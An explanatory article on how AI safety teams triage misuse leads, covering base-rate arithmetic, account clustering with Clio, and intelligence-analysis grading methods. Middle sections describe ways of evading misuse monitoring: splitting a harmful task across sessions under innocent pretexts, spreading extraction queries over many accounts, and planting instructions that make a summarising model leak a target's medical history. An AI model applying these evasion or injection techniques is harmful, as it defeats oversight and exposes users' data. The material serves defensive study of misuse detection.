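# How AI safety teams decide which new misuse threats to investigate first

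## Why misuse teams cannot investigate everything

People use AI systems to write scam messages, break into computer networks and run fake social media accounts. The companies behind the largest systems employ staff to find these users and stop them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its group Threat Intelligence, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its group Intelligence and Investigations. Google has the Google Threat Intelligence Group, whose *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini models.

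Misuse teams get far more warnings than they can look into, so they have to decide which to investigate first. That decision is hardest for new kinds of misuse, because the teams have the least evidence about them.

### What a misuse team does

Anthropic divides the work into six steps on its *Threat Intelligence* page. The team detects worrying activity, investigates what the user was doing and how, and attributes the activity, which means working out who is responsible where the evidence allows. It then disrupts the activity by banning the accounts. Next it strengthens the company's defences, for example by improving the classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless), and shares what it learned with governments, other companies or the public. The strengthening step matters a good deal for choosing cases, because a better classifier can stop everyone who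 later tries the same thing, while a ban stops only one user.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests cannot prevent all misuse, because some requests look the same whoever makes them, as OpenAI's principal investigator Ben Nimmo explained at a public event the company hosted in June (OpenAI, 2026). A voter who wants help with a tweet about a candidate is doing nothing wrong, but an employee of a foreign police force may ask for nearly the same tweet and post it from a fake American account. The harm lies in the deception, almost none of which appears in the request to the model.

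Teams learn of possible misuse from several sources, and most of the monitoring is automatic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run alongside conversations, each looking for a specific kind of harm. Another tool summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, because some misuse is visible only across many interactions. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Users and outside organisations also send reports. Investigators search for misuse themselves too. Those at Anthropic compare an account's behaviour with typical usage, check outside threat data against their own systems, and watch hacker forums.

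### What one investigation involves

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case that began with a tip from WhatsApp. The tip led investigators to a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in or around Poipet, Cambodia, whose users ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also posed as police. The users kept records of workers' debts and fines and discussed detention and escape, which suggested that some of the scammers were victims of trafficking. Investigators estimated from the scammers' messages that the operation may have reached hundreds of targets. Users mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this, and the total loss remains unknown. The company banned the accounts, shared technical traces with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to keep the operators from coming back.

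Attribution depends on many small clues. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, one of which produced comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Its operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, hid their location and asked for text in the voices of ordinary Americans. They also uploaded a work report describing their strategy. Albert Zhang, who worked on the case, said at the June event that the operators kept Beijing business hours. Investigators then had to find the comments on X, which was a separate job from reading the prompts. In the second campaign, investigators never identified which institution the operators worked for.

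Before acting, OpenAI's investigators have to test rival explanations, such as that a real citizen is commenting on his own country's politics. They also present the evidence to colleagues and get internal approval. Some cases fail partway through, and the investigator drops them and returns to the queue. Other cases grow. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-generated posts and ended up uncovering a fake expert community, a website of copied academic work and an index flattering to Russia. Investigators could not have predicted at the start how many hours that inquiry would take.

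### Terms for choosing between cases

- A *signal* is any single observation that might indicate misuse. WhatsApp's tip about the Cambodian scammers was one.
- A *lead* is one or more signals grouped into something an investigator could take up. Three flagged accounts that share a payment card make one lead.
- A *misuse pattern* is a way of using AI to cause harm that several actors use or could copy. Ordering comments in bulk from invented Americans is a pattern that any propaganda office could adopt.
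- *Severity* is how bad the harm is for those it reaches, if the lead is real and nothing is done. A plan to poison a reservoir is more severe than a fake ticket shop.
- *Scale* is how many people, systems or actors the harm reaches or could soon reach. Nimmo described tweets that came from a single prompt, of which one drew 155,000 views and another 57, because the first account had 800,000 followers and the second 800.
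- *Novelty* is how far a pattern differs from what the team already knows and can already detect. A familiar romance scam in another language has little of it.
- *Tractability* is the chance that investigating will reduce the harm, considered with the hours it takes. In 2024 OpenAI took an influence operation offline for about ten weeks with one ban, since the whole operation ran through a single point of access.

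Severity and scale both describe the harm if a lead is genuine, so teams have to judge separately how likely it is to be genuine.

### How many signals, and how many cases

Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the same months a year earlier. These totals are not counts of dangerous people, since the 2026 total includes accounts that broke the terms of service or connected from unsupported regions. Anthropic gives no breakdown that would explain the sixteenfold rise. Investigators cannot have examined 63,000 accounts a day individually, so automated systems must be making nearly all of these decisions.

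Misuse teams sometimes ban users by mistake. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3%. Banned users who appeal are more likely to be innocent than those who don't, so neither percentage is the error rate for all bans.

Investigated cases number in the dozens. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) put the total at over 40 networks disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. By June 2026 the count was 61 operations, or roughly two a month. Reports on single campaigns have continued since, including OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which added two in October. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026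 in seven areas of harm, from cyber operations to biological misuse. Anthropic chose those cases as the most notable and novel, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". They come from a larger body of work that includes a group analysis of 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026.

OpenAI publishes no equivalent of Anthropic's ban total. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government data requests and child-abuse reports, including 126,597 child-abuse reports in the first half of 2026. Its European filing, introduced by the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, covers only users in the EU and counts moderation actions rather than investigations.

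Neither company publishes how many investigators it has, how many leads they open, set aside or abandon, how many hours a case takes, or how long the backlog is. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how stretched the teams are or what share of serious leads goes uninvestigated. The argument that teams must choose among leads is based on investigators' accounts of their work and on arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of rare events

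The *base rate* of serious misuse, meaning the share of all conversations that involve it, is so low that most flags from even a good classifier are false. In a hypothetical example, a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which involve serious misuse. Its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which produces 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flags is real. Reviewing all 10,090 at five minutes each would take about 841 hours, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts, for a single day's traffic.

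In general, if *b* is the base rate of serious cases, *s* the share of them the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless cases it flags, then the share of flagged cases that are serious is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Here that is 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.00099999), or 0.9%. Varying *s* and *f* shows which improvement to the classifier helps.

| Serious cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Review hours |
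|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 841 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 842 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 91 |
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 16 |

Reducing false flags helps reviewers far more than catching more of the serious cases, which does almost nothing to raise the share of flags worth reading. But the classifier must wrongly flag only one in 100,000 harmless conversations before about half its flags are worth reading.

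The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a real search of this kind. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had not run on conversations between its models and outside contractors for eleven months, so the company had a model read all the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful touched on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model flagged about nine transcripts per million exchanges, compared with a thousand per million for the invented classifier. The result is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't show how much misuse, if any, the search missed.

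Companies now use AI for much of the reading. Nimmo recalled that a search for anything resembling a known Chinese operation used to return about 99% false positives, close to the figure in the first row of the table. Now AI agents do the searching, and a second layer of checks removes false positives. He called the result "orders of magnitude better", but OpenAI has not published error rates for this system. Zhang said that his agents work overnight and leave him about five potential cases to review in the morning.

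So people no longer have to do the 841 hours of work. Teams must still choose which cases to investigate, because every filter also discards some real ones. A second filter that keeps 90% of the true flags would reduce the 90 genuine cases a day to 81. Even a perfect filter would pass on all 90. If each took an investigator two days, which is an invented figure like the others, one day's traffic would create 180 days of work. Grouping cases by actor would reduce that, since one actor may account for many of the 90, but probably not to an amount a team can handle.

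### Why new threats are the hardest to rank

Most misuse is not new. OpenAI's October 2025 report described attackers adding AI to old methods to work faster, and a team can judge leads like these against earlier cases. A new pattern has few or none. If only one in 10 million conversations involves it, even a classifier built to detect it, with a false-positive rate of just 0.1%, would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations along with that one.

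New kinds of misuse usually have no classifier to flag them. A team has to know what a harm looks like before it can build a detector for it, so a new pattern tends to show up as an odd account, a tip or a forum post. A team that ranked leads by the number of flags would put such a lead last. This is partly why companies keep human investigators. OpenAI advertised for a *Technical Abuse Investigator* to look into activity "that falls outside existing safeguards".

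New patterns also lack an agreed category, so it may be unclear which specialist should lead, which rule the user has broken, or which past case is comparable. Old rules of thumb can also fail. Investigators used to take a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded sponsor, but Anthropic now finds that sophistication doesn't reliably show who is behind an operation, because AI supplies the skill.

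A team can lose a lot by waiting. In November 2025 Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026 it had found the same way of working in every class of actor it investigated, including lone individuals. But many new threats go nowhere. Some posts in the data-centre campaign had three views, which Zhang suspected came from himself, Nimmo and the operator. When a team has to decide what to investigate, both kinds of lead may consist of a few strange accounts.

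Other professions have the same problem. Intelligence analysts receive more reports than they can check, and the first hints of a surprise attack are often incomplete and ambiguous. Software security teams learn of more flaws than they can fix, so they must guess which ones attackers will exploit. Public health officials monitor symptom reports in which most unusual clusters are due to chance, but a new disease also begins as a few patients who fit no known diagnosis.

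## Grouping scattered signals into leads

Before a misuse team can rank leads, it has to decide whether a lead is a single message, an account, a group of linked accounts, or a misuse pattern. This choice can reverse the ranking even when the evidence stays the same.

### One loud account against forty quiet ones

In a hypothetical week, one account asks outright for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The model refuses nearly every time, and a classifier flags 60 of its messages. Forty other accounts ask for phone scripts in which a bank's fraud department persuades a customer to move savings to a "safe" account. The scripts share an unusual five-part layout, and all forty accounts were paid for with the same two cards. Each script reads much like call-centre training material, so the classifier flags only two messages per account. Fifteen more accounts use the same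 layout but have no other connection to the forty.

| Unit of ranking | Loud account | Quiet accounts | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | An open request for ransomware | Plausible training scripts | Loud account |
| Account | 60 flags | 2 flags each | Loud account |
| Group of linked accounts | 60 flags | 80 flags from 40 accounts | Quiet accounts |
| Misuse pattern | 60 flags | 110 flags from 55 accounts | Quiet accounts |

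Counting flags is a crude way to rank, but it isolates the effect of the unit. A team that investigates only accounts with ten or more flags would miss all fifty-five. The unit also affects the remedy. If the team bans all forty accounts, fifteen people still have a working script, and only a detector for the layout would catch them.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the 832 accounts in Anthropic's cyber study for risk and found that the most dangerous actors don't always use the most attack techniques. The group behind the largely autonomous attacks of November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors.

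Anthropic has had to stop handling distillation (training one model on another's answers) one account at a time. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba collected Claude's answers through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned those, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

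Single messages still belong on the list of leads, because one detailed request for help with a nerve agent matters even if nobody else makes a similar one. A sensible rule is to rank signals together in the largest group the evidence supports, and to regroup them when the evidence changes.

### Shared infrastructure and identity

The most direct links between accounts are details that are expensive or difficult to change, such as payment cards, phone numbers, devices and web hosting. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to one Claude account this way. Each site looked like an independent local newsroom, but the operator had registered all the domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them behind a single deployment. On 11 September 2025, the sites also published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

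Shared infrastructure can mislead investigators about who is connected, because criminals rent it. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese developers, since all three used the same proxy services. A shared proxy may therefore show only that two actors bought from the same seller. Even a single account's requests can come from more than one actor. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software call a model, and his requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners.

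### Shared technique

Investigators can also link accounts by how their users work. One actor in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, but his custom program asked for 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts whichever account he used.

A shared technique helps link accounts only if it is rare. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of their 832 banned accounts used AI to develop malware. Linking everyone who did so would join 156,520 pairs of accounts, most of them presumably unrelated. If a share *p* of accounts has some trait, about *pN* of *N* unrelated accounts will have it by chance. A script layout that one account in 10,000 uses would turn up in about 100 of a million unrelated accounts. Requiring a second trait, equally rare and independent of the layout, cuts the expected number to 0.01.

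Real traits are often correlated. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so operators there tend to write in Russian and hide their location, and finding both clues adds little to finding just one.

Some links depend on judgement. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and extorts the owners, used separate tools and routines, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation. Links like these deserve less confidence than a link based on a shared payment card because criminals copy each other, and they are getting weaker as the same AI-driven methods spread.

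### Automatic clustering

Investigators need a suspicious account before they can trace a payment card or a script layout. Clustering software groups similar conversations without a starting account, and a person then looks for groups that seem odd.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for grouping related conversations. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic. Another model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters by assigning each to the nearest cluster centre, moving every centre to the average of its members, and repeating until the clusters stop changing. A language model then titles and summarises each cluster and arranges the clusters under broader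 headings.

On 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In real traffic, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

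For general research, Clio discards clusters with few accounts or conversations to protect privacy. A minimum of 50 conversations would remove a group of 40 accounts that each asked for one script, so safety teams run Clio without these minimums and can trace clusters back to accounts. Clio cannot find a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

Anthropic has since added hierarchical summarisation, which analyses summaries of interactions together. The company developed it partly for models that operate a computer, where a request to click a button could be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. By March 2025, Anthropic's investigators were using both Clio and hierarchical summarisation on misuse cases (Anthropic, 2025). Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 Anthropic let three outside research institutions run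 studies with it.

Actors can make clustering harder by varying their requests. Earlier spam campaigns pushed identical content, but *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of influence operations on Telegram, notes that language models make such surface signals easy to avoid. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) considers an attacker who spreads queries over 50 accounts, each as active as a typical user, so that only the accounts' joint behaviour could reveal the attack. Those 50 made up 14–50% of the accounts in the experiment, but would be 0.05% of 100,000 real accounts.

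### Harm split across sessions

Clustering groups similar conversations, so it can miss an attacker who splits one harmful project across dissimilar sessions. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested this attack and a defence against it. They split two goals, making a phishing kit (a fake login page and an email that lures victims to it) and making an incendiary device, into subtasks with innocent pretexts. In one session, for example, the user asked for a copy of a login page as part of a "site migration".

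One study tested the subtasks on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sending them either all in one message, over several turns of one conversation, or each in a fresh session. There were 20 runs per combination and 1,080 in total. An AI judge checked the combined output of each run against a list of components, and a run succeeded if it produced at least half of them. The success rate was 18.7% for one message, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. Splitting the work did not meaningfully help against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

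The Magnet defence keeps a checklist of harmful components for each user. A language model reads the assistant's answers from each session and records which components appear as a row of ones and zeros. Magnet then combines the rows so that any component marked once stays marked. If one session yields a login page (1, 0, 0) and a later one yields a lure email (0, 1, 0), the user's total is (1, 1, 0), or two components of three. Harmless and repeated sessions don't raise the total. Magnet flags a user whose total reaches a set share of any attack's components.

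Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 test cases. F1 combines the two percentages in the table into one score.

| Detector | What it judges | Flags that were real | Attacks caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression | The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | The user's running checklist | About 95% (implied by the other figures) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

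Most of the gain comes from simply looking across sessions. If half the cases were attacks, Magnet caught about five more of them than compression did. When the researchers copied one attack session 25 times to crowd out the others, compression's catch rate fell from 59% to 43% and Magnet's from 73% to 66%. With 15 copies, compression did better than Magnet, at 71% against 62%. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any detector, although Isak and Dressman write in their introduction that it weakens compression.

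The results would be worse in real traffic. On the same assumption, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless cases. If one user in 100,000 were assembling an attack, it would flag about 4,800 innocent users for each attacker it caught. The true figure could be lower, because the harmless cases included failed attacks, which are harder to distinguish from successful ones than ordinary conversations are.

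Isak and Dressman also assumed an attacker who stays on one account, and they tested only two kinds of harm. Magnet needs experts to break an attack into components first, so it would miss a new misuse pattern.

### How a lead grows

In the Russian influence campaign that OpenAI reported in August 2026, the AI-written posts that started the inquiry typically drew few views, so a team that ranked each post separately would have put them near the bottom. But many of them promoted the same organisation, the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community in Israel.

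Its website gave the investigators much more information. They checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One paper on migration was credited to an Australian food scientist. An article on Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition", which suggested machine translation because "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

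A second ChatGPT user's activity added a dozen Telegram channels to the lead. This user wrote about the institute, made logos for the channels, and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels in Russian. The channels were aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than the institute's own accounts.

The website's articles did not come from OpenAI's models, so searching only ChatGPT conversations would have found just the advertising. The team would also have had to rank the lead again as it grew, since a network with a dozen channels is much larger than a few unread posts.

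OpenAI's investigators could not determine how the operators in Russia were related to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

### Splitting and merging by mistake

A team that treats parts of one campaign as separate cases sees several small problems and may close them all. The per-session detector missed more than half of the attacks for this reason, and rules that apply to one incident at a time have the same weakness. Bans can also split a case. The attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada turned out to have a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI had banned the first.

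Teams can also mistakenly merge unrelated people into a campaign that does not exist. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Another was an engineer building an internal system for a state-owned company. Grouping the requests by account network would have put both customers into one operation, along with thousands of unrelated people.

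The text of conversations cannot always show whether users are working together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the same visible cluster can come from one group pooling its answers or from several independent users. Merging can also harm a single user. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) warns that a defence that combines someone's unrelated past questions may find a harmful purpose that was never there.

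The harm from wrongly grouping signals depends on what the team does next. If it is choosing what to read, a bad group wastes an hour or so, but if it is banning accounts, innocent people lose access. Teams can therefore group loosely when they search and require stronger links before they act. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) determines how strong the evidence of manipulation is before examining which accounts took part. Misuse teams could work in the same order, which makes it harder to pick accounts that fit a theory.

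### The privacy cost

Linking accounts means examining more people, many of whom will be innocent, and it can misidentify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers matched people's online accounts by comparing embeddings of AI-written summaries. This narrowed the candidates, but even highly similar pairs of accounts did not reliably belong to the same person.

Summaries can also reveal private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations designed to be grouped in the same cluster as a target's medical chat. These conversations contained instructions for the summarising model to reveal the target's details. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic target chats. An audit that Anthropic commissioned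 for its 2026 pilot re-identified nobody, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not rule out their attack. An actor might use the same technique to plant misleading summaries for a misuse team, though they did not test that.

Safety runs pose a greater privacy risk because Clio's privacy minimums are off and the results can be traced to accounts. Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorised staff. Even so, *CanaryBench* (2026) warns that people who fear their questions will appear in an analysis may stop asking for help with sensitive problems.

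### What a lead's record should hold

A team should write down what a lead contains before scoring it, because estimates of severity and scale depend on what the lead includes. Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity before they scored its risk. OpenAI described its August case under four headings: the actor, the AI activity, the activity elsewhere and the impact. A record used for ranking should also list the links between signals, any doubts about those links and the private data that staff opened. The record for the forty quiet accounts might look like this.

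| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and boundary | Group of 40 accounts; 15 others with the same layout listed separately as a possible pattern |
| Signals | 80 flagged messages, each with its date and source |
| Links | Two payment cards across all 40 accounts; a script layout that about one account in 10,000 uses |
| Other explanations | A firm that trains bank staff; a reseller with many customers |
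| AI activity | Phone scripts in the voice of a bank's fraud department |
| Activity elsewhere | No calls or victims found so far |
| Possible harm and reach | Loss of savings; number of people called unknown |
| Nearest earlier case | Bank impersonation scams, without this layout |
| Open question | Whether the 15 are copying the script or belong to the group |
| Private data opened | Billing records and the flagged messages, with the name of the person who approved it |
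| Last change | Date, reviewer and reason for the current grouping |

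## Judging how good the evidence is: methods from intelligence analysis

The record for the forty quiet accounts lists 80 flagged messages, two payment cards and a shared script layout, but it doesn't show how much a team should trust each piece of evidence. Intelligence agencies have had the same problem for decades, so they grade reports, compare rival explanations, use a fixed set of terms for probabilities and keep lists of warning signs. A misuse team can easily copy all of these methods, but the results were mostly disappointing when researchers tested them on working analysts.

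### Grading the source and the information separately

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. A report marked B3 comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true. Officers should judge the two separately, because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour and an unreliable one can report something true.

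The labels are vague. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains how likely a report was to be true, given only its letter or only its number.

| Source | Mean answer | Information | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
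| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: cannot be judged | not asked | 6: cannot be judged | not asked |

Suppose the team investigating the forty accounts also finds a hacker forum post in which a new user offers a "five-step bank script" for sale. The team might grade its signals like this.

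| Signal | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards paid for all forty accounts | A1 | The company's own billing records, which the payment processor confirms |
| A classifier flagged 80 messages as fraud | E3 | Most of its flags are false, and the scripts could be training material |
| Forum post offering a "five-step bank script" | F6 | Unknown poster, and nothing to compare the claim with |

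Even an E rating, which means an unreliable source, would overstate the classifier's reliability. Samet's officers gave such a source an 18% chance of being right, but fewer than 1% of the flags in the earlier example were real. The 80 flags also don't confirm one another, because they all come from one classifier, which may be making the same mistake each time.

Almost any new threat will start as an F6. Under NATO's rules, F means the source has no track record and 6 means analysts cannot compare the information with any known pattern. Samet left both grades out when he asked how likely a report was to be true, because nobody could sensibly turn them into a probability. A team that sorts its list alphabetically would put the forum post below an E5, which is a report it has good reason to disbelieve. It's better to keep F6 signals on a separate list to check. An investigator could compare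 the seller's sample with the forty scripts in ten minutes, and a match would change the 6 to a 2.

### How consistently analysts use the code

Samet describes a US Army field exercise in the 1960s in which fewer than half of the reports carried any rating. Of the ratings given, 74% were B2 and another 13% were other matching pairs, such as A1 or C3, so officers were hardly using the two scales separately. When students on an intelligence course graded test reports, they disagreed with the instructors' answers about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% of the time on accuracy. A flow chart of simple questions did not help them.

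Samet's captains gave much the same answers when he retested them two weeks later, but they disagreed with one another. Their probabilities for a "not usually reliable" source ranged from 15% to 70%. A one-step drop in credibility (the number) lowered their estimates about as much as a two-step drop in reliability (the letter).

Newer work has not settled whether analysts rate information less consistently when a grade's letter and number disagree. In 2023 David Mandel and colleagues reported that analysts were more consistent when the two agreed, as in A1, than when they clashed, as in A5. Researchers then had 74 Canadian and British analysts rate the same codes twice and used a different formula to measure the differences between their ratings. These analysts were least consistent on the matching codes. Applying the new formula to the 2023 data removed the original effect. The researchers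 also tested 175 members of the public, who judged the codes much as the analysts did.

Samet's own data provide the best defence of the code. His captains disagreed about what the grades meant in numbers but largely agreed on their order, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. That may be good enough for sorting reports from better to worse, but not for a team that wants to multiply the chance that a lead is real by the harm it could do. For that, Samet suggested a single number for the likelihood that a report is true, and 21 of his 37 captains also favoured replacing the double rating with a single scale.

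### Comparing rival explanations

The next step is to decide which explanation the signals support. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, then marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, because it doesn't help choose between them, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on any single item and lists future observations that would change it.

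Heuer counted only the inconsistent evidence because most evidence that fits a favourite theory fits other theories too. The table applies his method to the forty accounts, with C for consistent and I for inconsistent. The percentages are invented, and each gives the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if a given explanation were true.

| Evidence | Fraud crew | Firm training bank staff | Reseller with many customers |
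|---|---|---|---|
| Two cards pay for all forty accounts | C, 60% | C, 60% | C, 60% |
| All forty use one rare script layout | C, 80% | C, 80% | I, 5% |
| Scripts move savings to a "safe" account | C, 90% | I, 30% | I, 10% |
| No victims found so far | C, 70% | C, 100% | C, 100% |
| **Items against** | 0 | 1 | 2 |

ACH picks the fraud crew. But suppose that of earlier leads like this one, 10% turned out to be fraud crews, 70% training firms and 20% resellers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, takes that history into account. If the items are independent, the probability of each explanation is proportional to its share of past leads multiplied by the percentages in its column:

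- Fraud crew: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.0302
- Training firm: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.1008
- Reseller: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.0006

Dividing each by the total of 0.1316 gives 23% for the fraud crew, 77% for the training firm and under 1% for the reseller. ACH goes wrong because it doesn't include the base rate, which matters a great deal in misuse work. A 23% chance of a forty-account fraud operation may still justify an investigation, but the team should know that it is probably looking at a training company.

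### Does the method help analysts?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran the most direct test of ACH in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. They studied 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had been in the job for an average of 14 months. A randomly chosen half received a half-day of ACH training and were told to use the method, while the other half received neither.

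Every participant had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, which ranged from 5% to 45%, and how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, he was most likely to be from the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%, although the Dengo tribe was the largest.

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Untrained group |
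|---|---|---|
| Used all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how telling each piece was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The smaller totals exclude analysts whose working didn't allow the comparison. ACH made people more thorough but no more accurate. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed Heuer's rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence, so the experiment is better evidence of how ACH performs in practice than of how it would perform if people followed it properly.

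Other studies have found similar results. In 2019 Martha Whitesmith found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Dhami and colleagues also review a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, in which ACH reduced the bias only among people with no experience of analysis. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) adds that working through the evidence item by item discourages analysts from noticing when two items depend on each other. That would be a problem for the forty accounts if people who bought the same script also tended to buy accounts from the same seller.

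Defenders of ACH reply that real cases don't come with four tidy explanations and exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method which fails on a simple problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. This is only partly convincing, because their task supplied all four explanations and so could not test whether ACH helps people think of one they had missed. That is probably the help a misuse team needs most. An investigator who has to write down "firm that trains bank staff" as a possible explanation may go and check it. Heuer also thought the matrix would help groups discuss their disagreements, but there is little evidence on that either way. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

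For a misuse team, the sensible compromise is to keep the list of explanations and drop the counting. Several investigators can then estimate the probability of each explanation separately, and the team can average their estimates. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found in experiments that averaging analysts' estimates made them more accurate, and that giving more weight to analysts whose probabilities were logically consistent improved accuracy further.

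### Putting a probability into words

A team lead who reads that a case is "possibly" the work of a fraud crew may take this to mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance. In 1951, the CIA's estimates office wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

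US intelligence agencies now have fixed meanings for words that express likelihood. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, sorts these words into seven bands of probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
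| Almost certain | 95–99% |

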